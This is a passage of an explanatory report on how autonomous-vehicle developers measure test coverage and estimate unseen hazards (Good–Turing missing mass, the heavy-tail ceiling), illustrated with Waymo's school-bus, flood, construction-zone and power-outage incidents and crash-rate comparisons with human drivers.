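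Concentrating on rare events can greatly reduce the testing needed for a known hazard. Suppose a fleet meets someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road once every 100,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that it hits such a person at most once every 100 million miles. With ordinary driving, the developer would need 300 million miles without such a collision. Those miles would contain about 3,000 encounters, so 3,000 staged crossings without a collision would support the same claim, provided that they are independent and resemble real ones, and that the assumed encounter rate is right. The developer can stage only hazards it knows about. For hazards that nobody has identified, the relevant quantity is the missing mass, the total probability of every kind of situation that has not yet appeared in the data.

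## Can testers estimate what their data has missed?

Testers can estimate the total probability of the situations missing from their data without knowing what those situations are. They base the estimate on how many kinds of situation appear in the data exactly once. The estimate can be far off for very rare hazards, and it depends heavily on how testers define a kind of situation. Most developers use a simpler measure, the share of conditions on a list that appear in their data.

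### Coverage as a checklist

The list usually describes the operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposed ways to measure whether scenarios extracted from recorded driving cover all relevant aspects of that domain. Suppose the list includes rain, darkness, junctions and cyclists. A test set covers the list if each item appears in at least one scene, even if no scene shows a cyclist at a dark junction in the rain.

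Testers can check combinations as well as single conditions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers usually look at one factor at a time, or at two or three together. They stop there because the number of full combinations grows quickly. With 10 attributes of 5 values each, for example, there are 1,125 pairs of values but 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, full combinations. Each image contains 45 pairs, so a developer could cover all the pairs with 50 well-chosen images. A set of 10,000 images could cover every pair many times and still include at most about 0.1% of the full combinations.

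That 0.1% may be less alarming than it looks, because some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day, and a few common ones make up most driving. The 10,000 images might represent 99% of the situations a vehicle encounters, or only 60%. Testers cannot tell which from a checklist, because it gives every item the same weight.

### Scenario graphs, learned features and neurons

Attributes such as weather and road type do not describe where road users are relative to one another, so Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each moment of traffic into a graph. Each road user is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that one is ahead of the other, beside it or coming the other way. The researchers defined 18 small patterns by hand, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, and searched for them in 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US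 cities, and 2,050 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so more than a third of the road users were in situations the list did not describe.

The search also revealed specific gaps in the simulated data. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and may expose something in front of it. Cut-outs at intersections occurred in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 0.3% of the CARLA scenes. A developer could fill that gap by simulating more of these cut-outs. But this method only finds gaps relative to Argoverse, so it would miss any situation that both datasets lack.

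Sorting scenes by hand is slow, so some researchers automate it with features that a neural network has learned. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 scenes from the vehicles of Nuro, an autonomous-driving company. They trained a large vision-language model to label the scenes with 68 kinds of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce those labels from features that the vehicle's perception software already computes. On 2,000 test scenes, the small model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.80 out of a possible 1. The model took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a human annotator.

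The score of 0.80 measures how accurately the model labels scenes, not the share of hazards that the data covers. The model also cannot add new kinds of conflict to the list, which in this experiment left out conflicts involving a single driver, such as running off the road.

Neuron coverage, which needs no list of situations, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Researchers adapted it from conventional software testing, in which testers check that their tests run every line of code. That check finds untested lines, but running a line once does not prove it correct. Activating a neuron once proves even less, because the network's output depends on many neurons in combination. For example, ordinary pictures of pedestrians and of bicycles might activate every neuron that responds to a person pushing a bicycle, in which case adding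 a picture of such a person to the test set would not raise neuron coverage.

Experiments also count against neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to increase it. The resulting tests found fewer defects, and the inputs looked less natural. A developer who aims for high neuron coverage could therefore end up with a worse test set. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) compared existing test methods and concluded that many are not both effective and valid.

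People who test these systems know that their data has gaps. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 of them, 59% of whom worked at research institutes. In the follow-up answers, 58.9% mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases, and 50.7% mentioned the gap between simulation and reality. The follow-up was voluntary, so these percentages may not be typical. One respondent wanted a scenario in which a car driving fast through heavy fog at night meets a black animal. Most checklists would include fog, night and animals, so this respondent was asking for a combination of them. The survey does not show how often a vehicle would encounter a situation missing from the test data.

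### Counting the kinds that appear once

The Good–Turing estimate addresses that question. Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while working on Enigma, the German navy's cipher machine. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that part of each Enigma key was a three-letter sequence that an operator picked from a book. Operators tended to pick some entries repeatedly, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to be one the codebreakers had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

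Suppose testers have *n* independent observations and sort them into kinds. If *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ *N*<sub>1</sub> / *n*.

A tester can see why by removing one observation at random and checking whether its kind still appears in the rest of the data. The kind disappears only if it appeared exactly once, so the chance of this is *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. This is the chance that an observation's kind is absent from the other *n* − 1, which is almost the same as the chance that the next observation's kind will be absent from all *n*.

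A kind with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> to the expected missing mass and *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> to the expected value of *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. These terms differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 when the kind is rare. McAllester and Schapire show that *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n* overestimates the missing mass on average, but by no more than 1/*n*.

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 separate encounters, and 400 kinds of situation appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 400/100,000, or 0.4%, so about 1 in every 250 future encounters would be of a kind not in the data.

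In any one dataset, the estimate can be wrong by chance. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

missing mass ≤ *N*<sub>1</sub>/*n* + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/*δ*)/*n*).

For 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05) and 100,000 encounters, the second term is 4.56 × √(4.09/100,000), or about 2.9%. The upper limit is therefore 3.3%, eight times the estimate. The limit would be 2.9% even if no kind appeared exactly once. Testers would need about 5.3 million encounters to reduce the second term to 0.4%.

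The limit is high partly because it has to hold for every distribution of situations. The typical error is much smaller. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error after *n* encounters is at most about 0.62/*n*, even for the least favourable distribution. With 100,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.25 percentage points.

Testers can obtain a tighter limit by recording another 100,000 independent encounters and counting how many are of a kind that the first batch lacked. They can then treat the first batch's missing mass as an ordinary proportion, like a failure rate. If 400 of the new encounters are of unfamiliar kinds, the 95% upper limit is about 0.43%. If none are, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.003%.

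An error of 0.25 percentage points is too large for a safety engineer who needs to know whether the missing mass is one in a million or one in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can have a small relative error for every distribution, however much data testers collect, unless they assume something about how common the situations are. For example, suppose 1,000 kinds of hazard each have a probability of one in a billion per encounter. Their combined probability is one in a million, but a dataset of 100,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case they add nothing to the estimate.

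### Uses in driving data and software testing

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues asked when a developer can stop collecting driving data. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to complete the set. In their method, engineers first sort recorded driving into scenario types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and count how often each occurs. They then add one imaginary type, choose a probability for it, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. If the real dataset is larger than the number of draws needed, and no new type has turned up, they can treat their list as including every type at least as probable as the imaginary one.

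In one example with 45 types of highway scenario, the engineers needed 46,561 scenarios for a 99% chance of seeing every type, including an imaginary one that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They had 50,000, which was enough. If the imaginary type made up 1 in 100,000, they would have needed 512,982. The imaginary type accounts for nearly all of the requirement because the common types appear long before it does. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> to 0.01 for the 1-in-10,000 type alone gives an *n* of about 46,000, so the method is close to the zero-failure calculation, with the discovery of a type in place of a failure.

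The figures illustrate the method but are not evidence about real highways, because Hauer and colleagues invented three of their four distributions, including this one. The fourth came from real city driving, but its creators had defined six scenario types by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, which made it impossible to discover a seventh. Hauer and colleagues also warn that, whatever the calculation implies, more driving in flat areas is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains.

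The method limits the probability of each missing type, but not their combined probability. Suppose 1,000 types each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios. A dataset of 50,000 scenarios would lack about 607 of them. Each would be well below the 1-in-10,000 limit, but together they would make up 0.6% of driving. The same dataset would contain about 303 of the types exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be 303/50,000, also 0.6%. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) reverses Hauer and colleagues' calculation by starting from the size of a dataset and calculating how rare a type must be to be missing from it. This is convenient for a developer who already has data, but it has the same limitation.

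Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate more directly. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of insects, in which each path an input takes through the program is a species. In a test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in the first 12 hours, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. If every crash not yet seen would take a new path, the chance that the next input causes such a crash can be no higher than the chance that it takes a new path.

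Ecologists also estimate the total number of species, including those nobody has seen. One formula adds *N*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*N*<sub>2</sub>) to the number already found, where *N*<sub>2</sub> is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the estimated total was about 6,371. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The earlier estimate was probably about 18% too high, possibly because this fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found, so they are not independent samples.

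Forecasts can also miss sudden changes. Ten minutes into the same test, Böhme's method predicted that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. Ecologists normally advise extrapolating to no more than twice the sample size. By that rule, a developer with 10 million miles of data could forecast how many new kinds of situation will appear in the next 10 million miles, but not in the next billion miles.

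One input or drive can also contain several new kinds. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give a hypothetical example in which the 100th run of a program reaches more than 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The standard estimate, the number of once-seen pieces divided by the number of runs, jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one once-seen piece, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. In tests on real software, the median error of their method was one-fifth that of the standard estimate.

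New kinds of object can also appear together in driving data. A test vehicle that passes a street festival may record stilt walkers, a stage and a horse-drawn cart in one drive. Testers can estimate the chance that the next drive will include something new by counting the drives that contain at least one kind seen only once. Counting drives instead of kinds keeps one unusual evening from dominating the estimate.

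### What counts as a kind?

Testers also have to decide what counts as one observation. If they count video frames instead of encounters, they will underestimate the missing mass. A camera might record the only stilt walker in the dataset for 10 seconds at 10 frames a second. Stilt walkers would then count as a kind seen 100 times instead of once. A dataset full of such one-off encounters could have an estimated missing mass of zero.

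The definition of a kind matters even more, because one that is too broad or too narrow makes even a correctly calculated estimate useless. Testers who put every image into the single kind "road scene" will estimate the missing mass as zero, while those who treat each image as its own kind, because no two are identical, will estimate it as 100%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. It extended the idea of missing mass to include kinds with too few examples, by calculating the total probability of all kinds that appear fewer than a chosen number of times. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. This finer sorting increased the share of probability in poorly represented kinds, although the recordings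 were the same.

With a still finer division of another sensor dataset, about 95% of the probability was in kinds with fewer than 5 examples. Pal and colleagues obtained the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. The match is weak evidence for their claim that such gaps are a general feature of machine learning, because a researcher can raise or lower the figure by choosing finer or coarser kinds. They also used the frequencies in the data as probabilities, which gives every unseen kind a probability of zero. Their figures therefore describe kinds with few examples and leave out the missing mass.

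For safety, a useful definition would group situations that the vehicle handles about equally well. If Uber's testers had treated all pedestrians as one kind, they would have counted the person crossing in Tempe as covered, even though the system did not assign the goal of crossing to people away from a crosswalk. They would have needed to separate pedestrians by where they crossed, and perhaps by whether they were pushing a bicycle. But testers often learn which distinctions matter only after the vehicle has failed.

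Labels can also hide new kinds. Suppose a dataset includes one refrigerator, one ladder and one loose horse on the road. If annotators label each separately, the data has three kinds that appear once. If the only suitable label is "other", the data has one kind that appears three times, and none of the three objects raises the Good–Turing estimate. Further "other" objects will not raise it either. Testers could partly solve this by describing a random sample of these objects in detail.

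Even an accurate estimate of the missing mass does not show how dangerous the missing situations are. Suppose 0.4% of encounters are of kinds missing from one dataset, mostly unusual vans and billboards, and 1 in a million of these encounters leads to a death. For another dataset, the share is only 0.001%, but the missing kinds include people lying in the road, and 1 in 1,000 of these encounters leads to a death. Multiplying the figures gives 4 deaths per billion encounters overall for the first dataset and 10 per billion for the second, even though the second dataset's missing situations are 400 times rarer.

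Pal and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of each kind of event by a weight for the harm it could cause. In their illustration, walking has a weight of 0.2 and a fall has a weight of 1. This works for kinds that testers have seen too rarely, because testers can still judge the harm. For a kind that nobody has seen, testers could assume the worst plausible harm. That would be safe, but it would make almost any missing mass look unacceptable.

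### The heavy-tail ceiling

Developers often improve a vehicle by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving again. How well this works depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few fairly common hazards or from a huge number of very rare ones. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

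After a billion test miles, the fleet has met about 1,000 surprises in either world, but the benefit of fixing them is very different. If surprises occur independently and every fix works, the expected results are:

| After a billion miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises encountered | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Different kinds encountered | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
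| Kinds encountered exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Rate after fixing every kind encountered | almost certainly zero | one per 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the engineers have fixed nearly 1,000 problems, but the vehicle is only about 1% safer. Koopman calls this limit on progress the heavy-tail ceiling. A long list of fixes is therefore poor evidence of safety unless the rate of new problems has fallen.

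Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell these two worlds apart. In the second, about 990 kinds of surprise have occurred once in a billion miles, so the estimated rate of surprises of unseen kinds is 0.99 per million miles, almost exactly the true remaining rate. In the first, the estimate is close to zero.

Developers could start to tell the two worlds apart long before a billion miles. After 20 million miles, they would have met about 20 surprises in either world. The chance that at least two of the 20 were of the same kind would be 87% if there were 100 equally likely kinds, and 0.2% if there were 100,000. A few repeats would therefore be strong evidence against the world with 100,000 kinds, and no repeats would be fairly strong evidence against the world with 100.

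This test works only if engineers keep the software unchanged. If they fix each problem as soon as it appears, no problem will recur in either world, but they can track the rate of new surprises instead. In the first world, the rate falls from 1 per million miles to 0.37 after 100 million miles and to 0.05 after 300 million. In the second, it is still above 0.99 after 300 million.

Before counting surprises, engineers also need a rule for deciding whether two are of the same kind. One sensible rule is to group two surprises together if fixing one would have prevented the other. A ladder and a refrigerator on the road could then count as one kind if the fix taught the vehicle to avoid any large object. Engineers could check by running the corrected software on recordings of both.

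General fixes would also help in the second world. Suppose the 100,000 kinds form 1,000 families of 100, and fixing any member fixes the whole family. A billion miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and fixing those would cut the rate of surprises by about 63% instead of 1%. Uber's change to its tracking rule after the Tempe crash was a fix of this sort. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman recommends generalizing from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations, and says vehicles will also need to detect when they are facing a surprise.

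The real world is probably a mixture. Suppose half the risk comes from 50 kinds of surprise that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing and fixing would cut the rate roughly in half. To halve it again, the fleet would have to drive about another 69 billion miles. A developer who measured only the early improvement might reasonably but wrongly expect it to continue at the same pace.

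Some kinds of robotaxi crash have happened more than once, such as Waymo's collisions with chains and gates, so at least part of the risk came from a recurring weakness. But the robotaxi record includes only crashes and spans many software versions. To estimate the remaining risk from kinds of surprise they haven't yet seen, developers would need to record the miles driven and every unsafe surprise under one software version, including near misses, and group the cases by a fixed rule. If most cases were the only one of their kind, fixing them one at a time would do little to reduce the risk.

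## Why do hazards that are rare per mile keep recurring across a fleet?

Once thousands of robotaxis are in service, they repeatedly meet situations that a test fleet would probably never encounter. The expected number of encounters is the rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. If encounters are independent and occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of meeting none in *m* miles is e<sup>−*λm*</sup>. For a situation that arises once every 10 million miles, this gives:

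| Driving | Miles | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road test | 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| One person's lifetime of driving | 880,000 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Waymo's fleet in one quarter | 50 million | 5 | 99% |
| A fleet five times as large in one quarter | 250 million | 25 | almost 100% |

The lifetime figure is an upper estimate based on Waymo's comparison of 220 million miles to more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. The last row is a realistic prospect because Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A fleet of that size would encounter the situation about twice a week.

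Vehicles may handle most rare situations well, but there are many kinds of them. Suppose there are 200 kinds, each arising once every 10 million miles, and the vehicles make an error in 5% of encounters. Engineers who drove a million test miles would expect one error. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would make about 50 errors in that time, or four a week.

This arithmetic explains why new kinds of error keep appearing, but it doesn't fully explain why the same error returns after a company announces a fix, as has happened to Waymo with school buses and freeway construction zones.

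### Stopped school buses

Children often cross the road in front of a stopped school bus. Texas law therefore requires drivers to stop for a bus with its stop arm out and wait until the bus moves off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report of this incident. The agency noted that Waymo's fleet, which it estimated at 2,000 vehicles, was driving about two million miles a week, and inferred that other incidents were likely. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six.

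Waymo explained the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that a vehicle waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it on. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and recalled the earlier software in December. It reported no collisions.

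Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 15 million miles in that time, or 1.2 million miles per citation. The fault was more common than that, because some incidents, including the first one Waymo identified, did not lead to a citation. If incidents had occurred only once per 1.2 million miles, a million-mile test of the new release would have had a 44% chance of missing the fault.

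The violations continued after the fix. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin district complained that five of the 19 had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the software updates. Some of those five may have involved vehicles that Waymo had not yet updated, but that can't explain later violations. In early December the district provided its car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two vehicles. According to School Transportation News, two or three more violations followed.

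Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was working with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Such data could help the software recognise a bus and its signals. It would help less with the fault behind the recall, which arose from a prediction about whether the vehicle was blocking someone. That kind of fault is hard to find in a car park without ordinary traffic.

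A later incident had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo vehicle that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a bus that was picking up students. The vehicle sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, so the two incidents are different kinds of failure, even though they would look alike to a bystander.

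### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. It said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fleet drove much further after the fix than before it, so this doesn't by itself show that the fix had no effect.

Waymo's vehicles drove about 18 million miles in the roughly nine weeks that the faulty release was in wide use. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) puts Waymo's total at 127 million miles at the end of September 2025, and it had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. Subtracting the miles driven before the fix was complete leaves roughly 130 million, about seven times as many as the faulty release drove. If NHTSA had counted twice as many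 incidents after the fix as before it, the rate per mile would still have fallen by about 70%, but with seven times as many it would not have fallen. The agency has not published the number of incidents, so either is possible. Miles are also an imperfect measure here, because vehicles meet no school buses in the summer holidays.

Waymo says it has received no citations for this behaviour since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). At the earlier rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would have received more than 25 in April and May. Unless schools or police became much less likely to issue citations, the vehicles have improved a great deal. But the recall fix was complete in November 2025, so something Waymo changed later probably caused part of the improvement.

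Comparing the vehicles with human drivers is harder, because it requires a count of how often each encounters a stopped school bus. Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it believed the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That is a low standard. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, and the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025 (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.3% of that number, so its vehicles were better than average that autumn only if they accounted for more than 0.3% of all encounters with stopped buses.

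### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be impassable, but it only slowed the vehicle and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this one event, but the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. A faulty bolt may be present in only some of the cars recalled for it, but when cars share software, one failure can be enough to show that the whole fleet has the same defect.

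One event is almost no guide to a rate, since at 95% confidence the number expected over the same distance could be anything from 0.03 to 5.6. Waymo still acted the same day. While it worked on a permanent fix, it began keeping its vehicles off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This reduces exposure, but a vehicle that reaches an unexpected flood may still drive into it.

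Construction zones have caused more trouble. A Waymo spokesperson told Newsweek that the vehicles had driven on California highways for years before the company began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists what happened the following spring:

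- On 11 April, one vehicle in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. On 19 April there were five such events.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations dealt with closures.
- On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

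Waymo said that in the May events the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A perception test would not reveal the second fault. The new software was supposed to correct both faults and to slow the vehicle when it might be in a construction zone.

It didn't correct them well enough. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and on 9 November three vehicles entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. That made 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. The similar counts give little sign of improvement, though Waymo's freeway mileage probably differed between the two periods. At its earlier pace of 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in those 40 days, which works out to one incident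 per 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because much of the driving was on ordinary streets.

A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that repeated entries into zones with workers present were an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped using freeways elsewhere.

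On 20 November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for vehicles that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had already corrected the hand-signal fault with software but was temporarily keeping vehicles off freeways to address the closed-lane fault. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, describes the hand-signal fault as a problem at junctions where a person directs traffic. Like Koopman's worker with a stop sign, a police officer at a green light changes the meaning of a signal that the vehicle otherwise handles correctly thousands of times a day.

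### Why failures come in clusters

Of the 24 construction-zone incidents above, 15 happened on three days. Human drivers respond to a confusing closure in different ways, but vehicles with identical software tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose 20 vehicles reach a closure in one night, and each has a 5% chance of driving into it. On average, one will. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more drive in is 0.3%. If they all respond alike, there is a 5% chance that all 20 drive in and a 95% chance that none do. A real fleet is somewhere in between, because each vehicle arrives in slightly different traffic and light.

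Three vehicles in the same closure are nearly three times as dangerous to the workers as one. But because their outcomes are correlated, they give engineers little more than one observation of how often the software misjudges closures, much like consecutive frames from one drive. Similarly, if 500 vehicles pass one well-marked closure safely, this is weak evidence about the next closure, where the cones may be further apart.

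A shared fault can also spread quickly. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the same school-bus error in vehicles in several cities within weeks. The fix reached all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days. Developers can limit the damage by installing each release on a few vehicles first. But if those vehicles drive only a million miles before the rest get the release, an error that occurs once every 10 million miles will usually not appear in that trial.

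### When one event reaches the whole fleet

A single outside event can also cause trouble for many vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

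The vehicles were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Such requests are normally few and easy to answer. During the power cut, vehicles across the city sent them at the same time, and the backlog left some vehicles waiting in the road. Waymo published its account of the outage in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

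A procedure that works for each vehicle can fail for a fleet if requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose the assistants for a hypothetical fleet can answer 10 requests a minute. If vehicles send 5 a minute, there is little delay, but if they send 20, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 30 minutes.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving vehicles in a particular order, which is hard for a company that treats each vehicle as independent. A test with one vehicle at one dark junction would not have revealed either problem. To find them, developers would have to simulate hundreds of vehicles together with the staff who assist them.

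Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced an update that would let them pass dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. If the vehicles ask for help less often, the queue will be shorter, but assistants will also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often assistants' answers prevent errors and how often they cause them, as the wrong answer in Austin did three weeks later.

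### The crash record over the same period

Waymo's vehicles have meanwhile crashed much less often than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Common types of crash account for most of the difference:

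| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear, with another vehicle | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

The human figures depend on several assumptions. Waymo increased them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and weighted them towards the districts where its vehicles drive most. The weighting is reasonable, since busy streets have more crashes, but it could introduce error.

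The IIHS study of July 2026 is an important outside check, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. The researchers took several companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo vehicle with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%.

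For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure, but the two sources do not agree in every city. In San Francisco, the institute found only 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police. In Austin, the institute found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

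### How both records can be true

The crash record covers few of the failures described in this section. The IIHS data ends in 2024, before the faulty school-bus release and Waymo's first public rides on freeways. Waymo's own comparison runs to June 2026 but covers only ordinary streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison.

Including every construction-zone incident would hardly change the result. If each of the 24 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, the expected number of injury crashes would be 0.24, compared with Waymo's total of about 182. An average over all crashes can hide a rare fault, just as an average over 10,000 pedestrians can hide the 5 with bicycles. Waymo reported no collisions in the October and November incidents at closed lanes, so they add nothing to a crash count. They could still have been dangerous,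 because a car entering a work zone at speed might kill several people.

A growing fleet can make more errors even as its error rate per mile falls. If Waymo halves the rate of an error while its fleet grows fivefold, the number of errors rises by 150%. Waymo therefore warns readers to compare rates instead of counts. Rates are the right way to judge whether its vehicles are improving or are safer than human drivers. But a road worker's risk depends on how often a vehicle enters the work zone, and more vehicles on the road can raise that frequency even as each becomes safer.

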